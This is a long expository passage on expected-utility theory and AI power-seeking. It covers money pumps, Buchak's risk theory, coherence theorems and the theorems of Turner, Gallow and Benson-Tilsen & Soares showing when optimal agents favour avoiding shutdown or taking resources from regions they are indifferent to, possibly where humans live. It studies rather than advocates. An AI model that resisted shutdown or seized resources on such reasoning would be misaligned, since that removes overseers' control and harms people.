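Thornley illustrates incompleteness with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Suppose someone prefers neither to the other. To test whether they are indifferent, we add a dollar to the egg. An indifferent person would now prefer the egg with the dollar, so someone who still prefers neither has a preferential gap, which violates completeness.

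The lamp controller has such a gap if it wants many lit steps and also wants the lamp to end dark, but has no rate for trading one aim against the other. It prefers one history to another only if the first is better on one count and no worse on the other. The history 111 has more lit steps than 100, but 100 ends dark, so the controller prefers neither. The history 110 has one more lit step than 100 and also ends dark, so the controller prefers 110 to 100, but it still has no preference between 110 and 111. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to give 111 the same number as both 100 and 110, and also give 110 a higher number than 100.

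*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) illustrates a failure of transitivity with cups of coffee. Suppose you can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and when you can't taste a difference, you prefer less sugar. But you can taste the difference between one lump and three, and you prefer three because you have a sweet tooth. So you prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. No numbers can represent this cycle, because the number for one lump would have to be larger than itself.

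Gustafsson's example of someone who violates continuity prefers two candy bars to one and either to sudden death, but won't accept any chance of death to get the second bar. Suppose death has utility 0 and two bars have utility 1. One bar must have a utility below 1, say 0.999. But then a gamble with a 0.9995 chance of two bars and a 0.0005 chance of death would be better than one bar for certain, and this person refuses it. The same problem arises for every number below 1. This person gives survival lexical priority, which means they compare lotteries by the chance of survival and consider candy only to break ties. *Math appendix for: "Why you must maximize expected utility"* shows that, without continuity, preferences that satisfy the other three axioms can be represented by a list of utility functions, where each one matters only if all the earlier ones tie.

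### The Allais choices

The best-known challenge to independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. The table shows four lotteries that depend on the same random draw.

| Lottery | 89% chance | 10% chance | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L2 | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| L3 | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| L4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer L1 to L2, because L1 makes them rich for certain. They also prefer L4 to L3, because both will probably pay nothing and L4 offers a much larger prize with almost the same chance of winning. But L1 and L2 differ only in the last two columns, where L1 matches L3 and L2 matches L4. In the 89% column, both lotteries in each pair have the same prize, so by independence that column shouldn't affect the choice.

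Let the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million be 0, m and 1. Preferring L1 to L2 requires m > 0.89m + 0.1, which simplifies to 0.11m > 0.1. Preferring L4 to L3 requires 0.1 > 0.11m, so no value of m is consistent with both preferences.

A review of Lara Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists three possible responses. We can give up expected utility theory (as Buchak does), call the preferences irrational, or describe the outcomes in more detail. For example, $0 in L2 may be worse than $0 in L4, because it comes with the regret of having turned down a certain million. If those count as different outcomes, the choices no longer conflict with the theory.

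### Buchak's alternative

In Buchak's theory, an agent has utilities, probabilities and an attitude to risk. *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak 2017) explains the theory by rearranging the usual probability-weighted average of utilities. We can get the same average by starting from the utility of the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement in utility, multiplied by the chance of getting at least that much.

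Her example is a risky start-up. It has a 0.2 chance of an outcome with utility 1, a 0.5 chance of 4, a 0.29 chance of 6 and a 0.01 chance of 7. The worker is sure of at least 1, has a 0.8 chance of at least 3 more, a 0.3 chance of at least another 2, and a 0.01 chance of another 1. This gives

1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01,

which is the ordinary expected utility. A stable job with utility 4 is slightly worse.

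Buchak then applies a risk function r to each of these chances. The function never decreases, and it satisfies r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. With outcomes x₁ to xₙ in order from worst to best, the risk-weighted expected utility is

u(x₁) + r(chance of x₂ or better) × (u(x₂) − u(x₁)) + … + r(chance of xₙ) × (u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)).

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², uncertain improvements get less weight, and the start-up is worth about 3.10, so the worker takes the stable job. If r(p) = √p, the start-up is worth about 4.88.

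The squared function also allows the Allais choices. Let $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities 0, 0.5 and 1. Then L1 is worth 0.5 and L2 is worth 0.99² × 0.5 + 0.1² × 0.5 ≈ 0.495, so L1 is better. L4 is worth 0.1² × 1 = 0.01 and L3 is worth 0.11² × 0.5 ≈ 0.006, so L4 is better.

Buchak has a representation theorem with strictly weaker axioms than expected utility theory needs. Preferences that satisfy these axioms determine a unique probability function, a unique risk function and a utility function that is unique up to scaling and shifting. The two theories therefore differ over which axioms a rational agent must satisfy.

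For someone predicting the lamp controller, the risk function can decide the answer. With the loose wire, the best policy that starts with button 2 gives utility 3 with probability 0.09, utility 5 with probability 0.1 and utility 10 with probability 0.81. Under r(p) = p², it is worth 3 + 0.91² × 2 + 0.81² × 5 ≈ 7.94, and the controller still prefers it to shutdown, which is worth 5. Under r(p) = p⁸, which is extremely cautious, the policy is worth about 4.87. The controller then shuts down, although its utilities and the wiring are the same as before. (No other policy that starts with button 2 does better, whatever the risk function.)

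### When the axioms matter

With a sound wire and no randomising, the controller chooses which of five histories will occur, so it needs only a ranking of them. Any numbers that put the histories in the right order lead to the same choice. Continuity and independence don't matter here, because they concern mixtures. A preference cycle could still leave the controller without a best history, and an incomplete ranking could leave it with several that it can't compare.

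With the loose wire, the gaps between utilities matter too, as they did for the walker with the umbrella. If we raise the utility of 111 from 6 to 9.8 and that of 000 from 5 to 9.5 in the invented table, and change nothing else, the ranking of all eight histories stays the same. With a sound wire, the controller still aims for 101. With the loose wire, shutdown is now worth 9.5 and the best policy that starts with button 2 is worth 8.1 + 0.27 + 0.95 = 9.32, so the controller shuts down.

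A controller also has to compare lotteries if it is unsure whether the wire is sound, even if the wire is in fact sound. A deterministic model therefore avoids the most disputed axiom only if the agent also knows its environment.

In a finite model, assuming continuity rules out less behavior than assuming independence. Suppose a controller has a lexical priority: it maximizes the chance that the lamp ends dark, and uses the expected number of lit steps only to break ties. With the loose wire, whenever two deterministic policies differ in their chance of ending dark, they differ by at least 0.009. Their expected lit steps can't differ by more than 3. An ordinary utility function that gives 334 points for ending dark and 1 point for each lit step therefore ranks these policies the same way, since 334 × 0.009 is just over 3. The controller's choices could reveal the lexical priority only if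 someone offered it lotteries with smaller differences in the chance of ending dark. The Allais choices, however, conflict with every utility function over amounts of money, even though they involve just four lotteries.

### The argument from sure losses

The usual argument for expecting an agent to satisfy the axioms is that an agent that breaks them can end up paying for something it could have had for free. Omohundro's traveller, who drives in circles between three cities, is a simple example. Philosophers call this a money pump.

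Gustafsson tells the story of a professor in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at $5,000. The professor prefers this to an associate professorship at $5,500, prefers the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and prefers the assistant post to the full one. The dean charges $20 for each swap, and the professor trades the full post for the assistant one, the assistant post for the associate one, and the associate post for the full one. The professor then has the original offer again but is $60 poorer.

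A professor who knew what was coming would stop trading partway through the cycle. Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The dean first offers to settle the full professorship at once for $20. If the professor refuses, the dean offers the associate post for free, and if the professor refuses that too, the assistant post. Working backwards, the professor would take the assistant post over the full one at the last offer, and so would take the associate post at the offer before. The initial choice is then between the associate post and the full professorship minus $20. The professor pays the $20, even though refusing all three offers would have secured the full professorship for nothing. Foresight doesn't prevent the loss, because the professor correctly predicts that they would accept a later offer if they refused the first.

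A similar money pump works against someone who violates independence. Suppose you prefer $1 million for certain to a one-half chance of $3 million, but prefer a one-third chance of $3 million to a two-thirds chance of $1 million. You hold a ticket with a two-thirds chance of becoming a coin toss for $3 million, and it is otherwise worthless. If it becomes the coin toss, someone will offer you $1 million for it, and you know you will accept. Keeping the ticket therefore amounts to a two-thirds chance of $1 million. You would rather have a one-third chance of $3 million, so you pay a small fee to rule out the exchange. But you could have had that chance for free by refusing the exchange.

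Gustafsson has only what he calls almost a money-pump argument for continuity. The person who puts survival before candy will pay a fixed fee to remove any chance of death, however small. That may be unwise, but the fee buys them a lower chance of death, so they don't face a certain loss.

A resolute agent, which keeps to the plan it made at the start, can avoid the pumps. The ticket holder could plan to refuse the exchange and then do so. Gustafsson objects that when the moment comes, the agent prefers the million all things considered, so refusing it would be irrational. If the agent avoids this by changing its preferences, that confirms that something was wrong with the original ones. This objection is serious if the question is how a rational person should choose, but it is weaker as a prediction about machines, since a designer could build one that keeps to its plans. Buchak also denies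 that sure losses show her agents to be irrational.

### Are there coherence theorems?

Writers on AI risk have often claimed that coherence theorems prove an agent must maximise expected utility or risk choosing something worse by its own standards. Thornley examined the theorems they cite and found that none proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that preferences satisfying certain axioms can be represented by a utility function, but it doesn't show that violating the axioms leads to losses. The same is true of Savage's theorem, which also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they constrain only beliefs. The complete class theorem, which concerns policies that no other policy dominates, already assumes completeness and transitivity.

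Thornley concentrates on completeness. Suppose someone offers the controller with two aims either the history 110 or a later choice between 111 and 100. It doesn't prefer 110 to 111, so it may wait. It doesn't prefer 111 to 100, so it may then pick 100, which has fewer lit steps than 110 and nothing to make up for them. The controller can avoid this by never picking an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. Having turned down 110, it must then pick 111. Thornley shows that, if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own choices, this rule protects it from every money pump for completeness and never requires it to act against a preference.

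Gustafsson considers a similar way out and rejects it because 110 is no longer available at the second choice, and he argues that a rational agent should choose only by what it can still get. He also constructs a longer series of offers in which an agent that ignores its past choices and guards against such losses is forced to pay. The dispute is therefore about whether an agent may take account of options it gave up. For a machine, this is a design question, because a program can store the options it has refused and consult them later, and the logic of preference doesn't rule this out.

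Gustafsson's arguments for full transitivity, and for the form of independence that the theorem needs, both rely on completeness. His money pump against strict cycles and his argument against outright reversals, such as the ticket holder's, don't require completeness. An agent with gaps in its preferences therefore still has reason to avoid cycles and reversals, but avoiding them isn't enough to give it a utility function.

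A critic replied to Thornley with a small theorem. Suppose an agent can name the amount it would pay to move from any possible world to any other, and no round trip makes it pay a positive total. Then if it would pay to go from the first world to the second, and from the second to the third, it wouldn't go from the third back to the first for free. Otherwise, that round trip would be a money pump. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cycles. It also assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every pair of worlds. The two ended up agreeing about the mathematics but not about whether earlier writers had made a mistake or had merely left out an assumption.

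### Would an advanced system avoid sure losses?

Even a perfect set of money pumps would only show that breaking the axioms can lead to losses. To predict that an advanced AI system will satisfy the axioms, we also need to expect it to avoid those losses. Adam Bales (2025), in *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, doubts this. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board has cyclic preferences even though each member has consistent ones. Boards that keep majority voting presumably lose little by it, or gain something else from it.

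A money pump harms an agent only if somebody knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right things to trade. Such a person can also use lies, threats or better information, and satisfying the axioms does not protect the agent against these. Satisfying the axioms also has drawbacks. Exact expected utility maximisation takes too much computation if the agent describes the world in detail, and developers could put the effort they spend on consistency into other abilities. Bales concludes that training may bring systems closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations they often meet, without making them do it exactly.

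Bales is less sceptical about completeness than Thornley, and suspects that the money-pump argument succeeds if the aim is to model a system's behavior. But Bales adds that we can't predict anything from expected utility until we restrict what the utility function may score, a problem discussed in the next section.

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) argues that the pressure towards consistency matters even if it guarantees nothing. An agent may notice that its preferences conflict and revise them, or its developers may revise them or select systems that waste less. Consistent agents may also outcompete inconsistent ones. In one of Grace's examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 for extra morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for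 a worse membership than the original $5 one. If the program's goal is for its user to have a good membership and keep their money, it has a reason to change, even though an outside observer could invent a goal that this sequence serves perfectly.

Grace expects such changes to be modest. Someone who is indifferent between buying and not buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls will probably settle on a price of about twelve, and is unlikely to acquire an entirely new desire. The resulting agent would resemble the original but waste less, and so pursue its goals more effectively. This guess about the direction of change is plausible, but Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure toward consistency is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become consistent and still make the Allais choices. Grace also finds it unclear whether an inconsistent agent should,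 by its own standards, want to reform.

Pressure to become more effective doesn't have to lead to expected utility either. *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* offers economies as a possible counterexample, since they have grown steadily better at getting things done but violate independence. People who care a great deal about some event spend money preparing for it, which leaves them with less influence if it doesn't happen. Adding a chance of the event therefore changes what the economy as a whole favours when the event doesn't occur.

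## Choosing what the utility function scores

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern preferences between lotteries over outcomes, but they don't specify what an outcome is. The lamp controller could score its sensor readings, its sensor readings plus the buttons it presses, or only the lamp's final state. This choice can determine whether a controller with an unknown goal will probably stay switched on.

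To compare the candidates, suppose we draw a utility for each outcome independently from one continuous distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Ties then have probability zero, and every outcome is equally likely to get the highest number. With a sound wire, the controller can pick whichever reachable outcome it likes best. The probability that it should press 2 is therefore the share of reachable outcomes that come after pressing 2. (Whether the goals of actual agents resemble such random draws is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

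### Three answers for one lamp

| What the utility function scores | Outcomes after shutdown | Outcomes after action 2 | Probability that action 2 is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete observation history | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
| Complete action-observation history | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |
| Last observation, marked "dead" or "alive" | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |

In the first row, shutdown leads only to 000, while action 2 leads to 100, 101, 110 or 111. With probability 4/5, the best of these five is one that action 2 leads to.

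In the second row, the utility function also depends on which buttons the controller presses. The four ways of pressing buttons after shutdown now count as different outcomes with different utilities. Another four outcomes follow action 2, so the controller is as likely to shut down as not.

In the third row, the utility function scores only the last reading and whether the buttons still work. The controller can end with a dark lamp and dead buttons, a dark lamp and live buttons, or a lit lamp and live buttons. Two of these three outcomes require action 2. Without the mark that records whether the buttons work, the only outcomes would be dark and lit. Half the time the controller would prefer lit and have to press 2 first. The other half it would prefer dark, which it could reach after either first press, so shutdown would never be the only best choice.

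The result falls from 4/5 to 1/2 when we describe the same events in more detail because the second calculation gives probability zero to every goal considered in the first. Any utility function over observation histories can be rewritten as one over action-observation histories that gives all four shutdown sequences the same number. But if we draw the four numbers independently from a continuous distribution, the probability that they are equal is zero.

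### Turner's pixels

Turner's own example is a larger version of the lamp. An agent watches a black-and-white image of 100 × 100 pixels and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips the first pixel at the first step, it "dies", and none of its later choices affect what it sees. If it flips the second pixel instead, it keeps control.

Flipping the first pixel kills the agent, which leaves a single observation history. After flipping the second pixel, the agent has 49 flips left and 10,000 pixels to choose from each time, which gives 10,000⁴⁹ = 10¹⁹⁶ observation histories. With independent draws, the probability that flipping the second pixel beats flipping the first is 10¹⁹⁶/(10¹⁹⁶ + 1). Turner states the result without probabilities. For every utility function over observation histories, at least this fraction of its permuted variants favours the second pixel or is indifferent. The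 next section gives the proof.

The same reasoning covers losses of control that fall short of death. Suppose flipping the first pixel only restricts the agent to two pixels from then on. It then has 2⁴⁹, or about 5.6 × 10¹⁴, histories left, and the 10¹⁹⁶ histories on the other side outnumber these by a factor of about 1.8 × 10¹⁸¹. (Turner gives 10¹⁸², because he rounds 2⁴⁹ down to 10¹⁴.)

If the agent scores action-observation histories, the advantage disappears, as it does for the lamp. A dead agent can still choose among 10¹⁹⁶ sequences of pixel flips, even though the flips have no effect. We can pair each of these sequences with one that starts with the second pixel and swap their utilities. The swap turns any goal that favours dying into one that favours living, and vice versa, so neither kind of goal outnumbers the other. Turner concludes that the best behavior for a typical goal of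 this kind would look like random twitching.

In his third case, Turner shrinks the image to 2 × 2 pixels and treats the problem as a Markov decision process. The agent sees the time and whether it is alive, and it maximises its average reward per step. The last image stays in place forever, so only that image affects the average. Turner counts one final image for a dead agent and 2⁴ = 16 for a living one, so 16/17 of the permuted variants favour survival.

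This count is too high under his rules. Each step flips exactly one pixel, so the number of black pixels alternates between odd and even. Only half of the 16 images can therefore appear at the end, and the fraction should be 8/9. The general point still stands, because the same small image allows 4⁴⁹ (about 3 × 10²⁹) observation histories after the second pixel. If the agent scored those histories, a preference for survival would be correspondingly stronger.

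Turner therefore ranks the effect as strong for observation histories, moderate for rewards that depend on states, and absent for action-observation histories. He suggests that giving AIXI a random utility function over observation histories might be far more dangerous than giving an optimal reinforcement learner a random reward function.

Chess programs show a similar effect. Some programs look a certain number of moves ahead and evaluate the positions they reach. When programmers replaced the evaluation with random numbers, programs that looked further ahead still beat those that looked less far. The programs that looked further ahead tended to choose moves that left their pieces more mobile, because a branch with more positions is more likely to contain a very high random number. A program that looks only one move ahead and scores each resulting position randomly has no such tendency.

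### What a switched-off controller can still do

The figure of 1/2 depends on letting the controller go on pressing buttons after shutdown. We could instead allow it only one null action at that point. Then one action-observation history follows shutdown and four follow action 2, and the probability of survival is 4/5 again.

More generally, if k distinguishable histories follow shutdown, the probability is 4/(4 + k). For example, if the buttons move freely for one more step after shutdown and then lock, there are two such histories and the probability is 2/3. The lamp behaves the same way in all of these versions, which differ only in which idle movements the model records.

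Turner points out that we can also move the other way by including the agent's previous action in its next observation. If the sensor reports which button the controller just pressed, observation histories are as detailed as action-observation histories, and the 4/5 in the first row of the table becomes 1/2.

A critic of Turner found this suspicious because adding a small device that only logs an agent's actions shouldn't remove the agent's reasons to stay alive. Turner replied that such a logger would be unusual, because it must keep recording the agent's choices even after an explosion has destroyed the agent. An ordinary security camera would not do that. The critic suggested imagining instead that the agent's motors end up inside a sealed box, where they still move but affect nothing outside.

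The same problem can arise without a logger. In some deterministic worlds, the complete present state determines every earlier state. If no two actions have the same effect, someone who knew that state could work out everything the agent had done. An agent that saw the complete state of such a world and assigned each state an independent utility would have no general tendency to preserve its options. Turner accepts this, though he notes that the argument fails if the agent can't see the complete state.

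The tendency to survive therefore depends on the agent not caring about some differences, especially differences in how it might behave while powerless. This indifference is plausible for many goals people would give a machine. For example, someone who builds a chess program has no reason to make it care how a disconnected motor twitches. But this claim about likely goals doesn't follow from expected utility theory.

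### Small worlds and grand worlds

In Gallow's model, Sia tends to favour choices that lead to more choices later, even though it may care about its own choices as well as their consequences. This result at first seems to contradict Turner's.

Gallow calls a decision a "small world" decision if at least one possible outcome could follow from more than one of the available acts. In a "grand world" decision, every outcome reveals which act Sia chose. The lamp decision is a grand world decision if its outcomes are action-observation histories. Observation histories alone also reveal the first press if the wire is sound, but not if it is loose, because 000 can then follow from either button.

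The difference matters when some acts have uncertain results. Suppose that for every outcome there is an act that is certain to bring it about, and that one further act might bring about any of them. In a small world, no utility function makes the uncertain act better than all the certain ones, just as no randomised policy beats the best deterministic one. In a grand world, Sia might like not knowing what will happen. Every act in a grand world is the unique best choice for infinitely many utility functions, including any that gives one number to all the outcomes in which Sia chooses that act and a lower number to all the others.

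Gallow thinks grand worlds are the right setting for arguments about catastrophe, and notes that Turner's group, like Benson-Tilsen and Soares, starts from small worlds. If Sia wants above all to calculate the digits of π, we shouldn't assume it is indifferent to interrupting the calculation to take resources from humans.

A preference for later choices still remains because waiting leaves more outcomes possible than taking a prize does. In Take or Wait with five prizes, Sia gets the fifth if it waits on each of the first four days. Each outcome records both Sia's choices and the prize it gets. Taking the first prize leads to one outcome and waiting leaves four possible, so if the outcomes' utilities are drawn independently from one distribution, Sia waits on the first day with probability 4/5.

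These are the numbers for the lamp with a null action. Taking a prize ends the game, so Sia has no further choices to record. Suppose instead that Sia must keep choosing "take" or "wait" until the fourth day, even though choices made after taking a prize have no effect. Eight sequences then begin with taking the first prize and eight with waiting, so the probability of waiting drops to 1/2. Gallow's and Turner's results are therefore compatible. They differ in whether an agent that has lost its influence still has choices that its utility function can distinguish.

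Gallow's example about keeping one's desires shows a milder effect of the same choice. Sia will later choose between prizes a and b, but can first change its desires so that it is sure to pick a. If it cares only about the prize, changing its desires is never better than keeping them, and is worse whenever Sia now prefers b. If it may also care about having changed, it can reach three outcomes: keeping its desires and getting a, keeping them and getting b, and changing them and getting a. If the utilities of these outcomes are drawn independently from one distribution, Sia keeps its desires with probability 2/3.

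### Can every behavior count as maximising something?

Scoring actions leads to a more basic objection, which Shah (2018) used in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* against the claim that a highly intelligent system must pursue goals. For any policy, a utility function can give the agent one point at each step if its action is the one the policy prescribes for the history so far, and zero otherwise. An agent that follows the policy earns a point at every step, which is the highest possible score, so it maximises expected utility.

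If the lamp controller always presses 1, for example, we can say that it values pressing 1. Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". Neither seems to be pursuing a goal, and there is no particular way to exploit either, yet each maximises some utility function.

The construction needs either a fixed horizon or a small change to the scoring. Suppose that shutdown ends the interaction and that the policy is to shut down at once, which earns one point. A controller that presses 2 instead loses the first point but can then earn two by doing what the policy prescribes for the remaining steps, so departing from the policy scores higher. Giving no more points after the first departure fixes this.

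Shah concludes that "this agent maximises expected utility" has no content if outcomes are complete histories of the world and of the agent's actions. The claim could have more content if outcomes were snapshots of the world at a single moment, but nobody has shown that an AI system must have preferences over snapshots, and such preferences can't capture everything we care about. In a deterministic world, the axioms require little more than a consistent ranking, and it would be surprising if that alone made a machine dangerous.

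Turner replies that the content comes from the choice of domain. Suppose we think the controller is equally likely to press either button. If we learn that it maximises a utility function over observation histories, drawn as in the first row of the table, the probability that it presses button 2 rises from 1/2 to 4/5. If we learn only that it maximises a utility function over action-observation histories, the probability stays at 1/2. So knowing that its preferences satisfy the axioms is evidence about what it will do only in the first case.

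Turner also argues that it is easy to write a goal over actions that produces any chosen sequence of actions, but much harder to write a reward over states alone that does the same. He challenged a critic to write a state-based reward for Pac-Man that makes the best player begin by circling the level counterclockwise. Such a reward exists, but it would probably look contrived.

These points don't refute Shah, who asked whether intelligence and consistency alone imply goal-directed behavior. Turner adds a premise about what the agent has preferences about, and the two eventually disagreed mostly over whether to call this an extra assumption. Someone who predicts that an AI system will resist shutdown has to defend that premise.

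Another critic of Shah argued that reinforcement learning usually grades later outcomes, so training would remove a preference for running in circles for its own sake. This is a good reason to expect some systems to care about outcomes, and Shah also thinks people may well build goal-directed systems. But this argument is about how people train machines, and its strength depends on what the training rewards. Grace's argument that inconsistent agents face pressure to reform also needs a premise about what agents value, because an agent that values its own twitching could become perfectly consistent and keep twitching.

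### When utility is a sum of rewards

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually give an agent a reward at each step and let it maximise the expected total. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals can be understood in this way. A reward is Markov if it depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. The total is then a special kind of utility function over histories, one that adds up a separate term for each step.

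Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, show what the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms imply if preferences are also memoryless, meaning that an agent's preferences about what happens next depend on its current state and not on its past. Let t be one transition, made up of a state, an action and the next state, and let τ be everything that follows. The agent ranks lotteries over τ in the same way whether or not t has just happened. The utilities before and after adding t therefore represent the same preferences. As the previous section showed, one must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant:

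u(t followed by τ) = r(t) + m(t) × u(τ), with m(t) > 0.

The constant r(t) is a reward, and m(t) is a multiplier on the utility of everything after t. If an empty continuation has utility 0, applying the formula to three transitions gives r(t₁) + m(t₁)r(t₂) + m(t₁)m(t₂)r(t₃). This is an ordinary sum only if the multipliers are 1, and an ordinary discounted sum only if they all equal the same discount factor.

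Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, reached a similar result earlier from seven axioms. In that result, the discount factor can vary with the state and action and can exceed 1, as long as the agent discounts the future in the long run. Pitis also proves that a standard problem with a fixed discount factor below 1 can reproduce the optimal policy's utility exactly, though its values for worse policies can differ from their true utilities.

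To get a plain sum, we need a further condition on preferences. Bowling and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out to specify exactly what goals must be like for the hypothesis to hold. For rewards without discounting, the extra condition compares two coin tosses. One gives either t followed by A, or B. The other gives either t followed by B, or A. An agent that simply adds rewards must be indifferent, since each toss gives it the same chance of t's reward, of A and of B. In symbols,

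r(t) + m(t)u(A) + u(B) = r(t) + m(t)u(B) + u(A).

If A and B differ in utility, this forces m(t) to be 1. Changing the odds of the tosses gives a constant discount factor instead. The condition is strong, since someone who cares less about the rest of an evening after bad news would violate it.

The invented utilities for the controller with the loose wire fail at an earlier stage. After the readings 11, the controller prefers ending with the lamp lit (utility 6) to ending with it dark (utility 1). After 01, it prefers ending dark (utility 4) to ending lit (utility 2). The lamp is lit at that point in both cases, so if the state is just the current reading, the controller's preferences aren't memoryless. We could solve this by including all earlier readings in the state and giving the entire utility as a reward at the last step. Any utility function over finite histories can be written as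 a sum of rewards this way, but the state then has to include the whole history.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied what happens when the designer can't enlarge the state. They considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of trajectories. For each kind, they found tasks that no Markov reward can express. They also gave efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward or report that none exists.

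*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) has a small example of a task that no Markov reward can express. An agent alternates between two states and can take action A or B in each. It should choose different actions in the two states, and it doesn't matter which action goes with which state. Let p_A and p_B be the total discounted rewards from always choosing A or B in the first state, and let q_A and q_B be the same for the second. The four policies have these values:

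| Action in first state | Action in second state | Total reward | Wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | p_A + q_B | Yes |
| B | A | p_B + q_A | Yes |
| A | A | p_A + q_A | No |
| B | B | p_B + q_B | No |

The values of the two wanted policies add up to p_A + p_B + q_A + q_B, and so do the values of the two unwanted ones. No choice of rewards can therefore make both wanted policies better than both unwanted ones. A reward machine, which stores a little information about the past, expresses the task by rewarding the agent for switching actions. A utility function over action-observation histories can express it too.

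*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* points out that rewards also can't express goals with incomparable or incommensurable outcomes. The lamp controller with two aims and no rate for trading one against the other is an example. A utility function over histories couldn't express its goal either, because its preferences violate completeness.

Summing rewards matters for power-seeking results because it makes the utilities of different histories depend on the same rewards. Suppose the controller receives a reward for each reading and adds up the three rewards. If we draw one reward for dark and one for lit, shutdown is best whenever dark has the higher reward, so the probability of survival is only 1/2. If we also mark each reading "dead" or "alive", there are three rewards to draw: d for dark and dead, a for dark and alive, and l for lit and alive. Shutdown is then worth 3d, and action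 2 is worth l plus twice the larger of a and l.

If d is the largest of the three, the controller shuts down, and if d is the smallest, it presses 2. Each case has probability 1/3. If d is in the middle and l is the largest, which has probability 1/6, it also presses 2. In the remaining case, a is the largest and l the smallest, and pressing 2 is better only if l + 2a exceeds 3d. For rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, this happens two-thirds of the time. The total probability of pressing 2 is therefore 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/9 = 11/18, or about 0.61. The 2/3 in the first table applies if only the last reading counts, as it does when that reading lasts forever and the agent maximises its average reward.

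### Adding up utility over regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares divide the world by place instead of time. The agent's utility is the sum of the scores given to the histories of separate regions. What happens in a region depends on that region's state and on what the agent does there. Actions can consume or produce resources, and the agent can move resources between regions. The agent is indifferent to a region if every possible history of that region gets the same score.

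Suppose an agent has one unit of fuel and wants to light three lamps in one room. Each lamp needs one unit of fuel and is worth 1 to the agent. Another room contains a bookcase that the agent could break up, without penalty, for two more units. If the agent is indifferent to the second room, burning the bookcase is worth 3 and leaving it alone is worth 1, so every optimal policy burns it.

Their theorem generalises this. If an agent is indifferent to a region, and resources from that region would let it achieve strictly more elsewhere, then every optimal policy takes resources from that region. The region could be the one where humans live. Thorstad includes this result among the power-seeking theorems in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, but the result doesn't rely on counting goals or drawing them at random. The theorem holds for every utility function that satisfies its conditions,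 so the question is which agents satisfy them.

An agent that values a region may still destroy it. If an intact bookcase is worth 1.5, leaving it alone gives 2.5 and burning it gives 3. The bookcase is safe only if it is worth more than 2, the value of the two extra lamps. But if taking the bookcase apart uses two units of fuel, the agent can't start, and if it uses one unit and yields one, the agent gains nothing.

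Additivity across regions also excludes some goals that people might want a machine to have. Suppose a lit lamp has value only while the bookcase in the other room is intact. No sum of separate scores for the two rooms can represent this goal, because the value of one room depends on the state of the other. Burning the bookcase to light more lamps would make the lamps worthless. Shah's twitching robot also falls outside the theorem, because more resources can't increase its score if its utility function rewards only the twitches it already makes.

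## Proving that most utility functions favour the action with more options

When we drew utilities for the lamp's observation histories at random, action 2 was best with probability 4/5. We can get the same fraction without random draws by taking any single utility function and counting how many of its permuted variants favour each action. Turner and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, at least as many variants favour the action with more options as favour the other, whichever function we start from. They left open whether having many suitable ways of swapping outcomes guarantees a bigger lead than having one. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, proved that it does, and extended the result to lotteries over any finite list of outcomes.

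### The theorem

Suppose there are d outcomes, so that a lottery x and a utility function u are both vectors with d entries. The expected utility of x is their inner product,

x · u = x₁u₁ + x₂u₂ + … + x_d u_d.

Let S and B (for "small" and "big") be the option sets of two actions, each with finitely many lotteries. An expected-utility agent compares the best lottery in S with the best in B. For a utility function u, we write V(S, u) for the highest expected utility of any lottery in S, and define V(B, u) in the same way. We say that u favours S or B if that set has the larger value.

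The orbit of u is the set of all vectors we can get by rearranging the entries of u. For example, the number of lit steps and the number of dark steps are in the same orbit, because each assigns 0 to one history, 1 to three histories, 2 to three histories and 3 to one history. Every utility function belongs to exactly one orbit, so a result that holds within each orbit covers all utility functions.

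The theorem is that if B contains n copies of S, then in every orbit at least n times as many variants favour B as favour S.

### What counts as a copy

A swap, or involution, exchanges some outcomes in pairs and leaves the rest alone, so doing it twice restores the original. For example, swapping 000 and 101 turns a lottery with probability 0.7 on 000 and 0.3 on 111 into one with 0.7 on 101 and 0.3 on 111. B contains a copy of S if some swap turns every lottery in S into a lottery in B.

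For B to contain n copies of S, there must be swaps φ₁, …, φₙ such that each φᵢ turns S into a set Bᵢ inside B and leaves every other copy Bⱼ unchanged.

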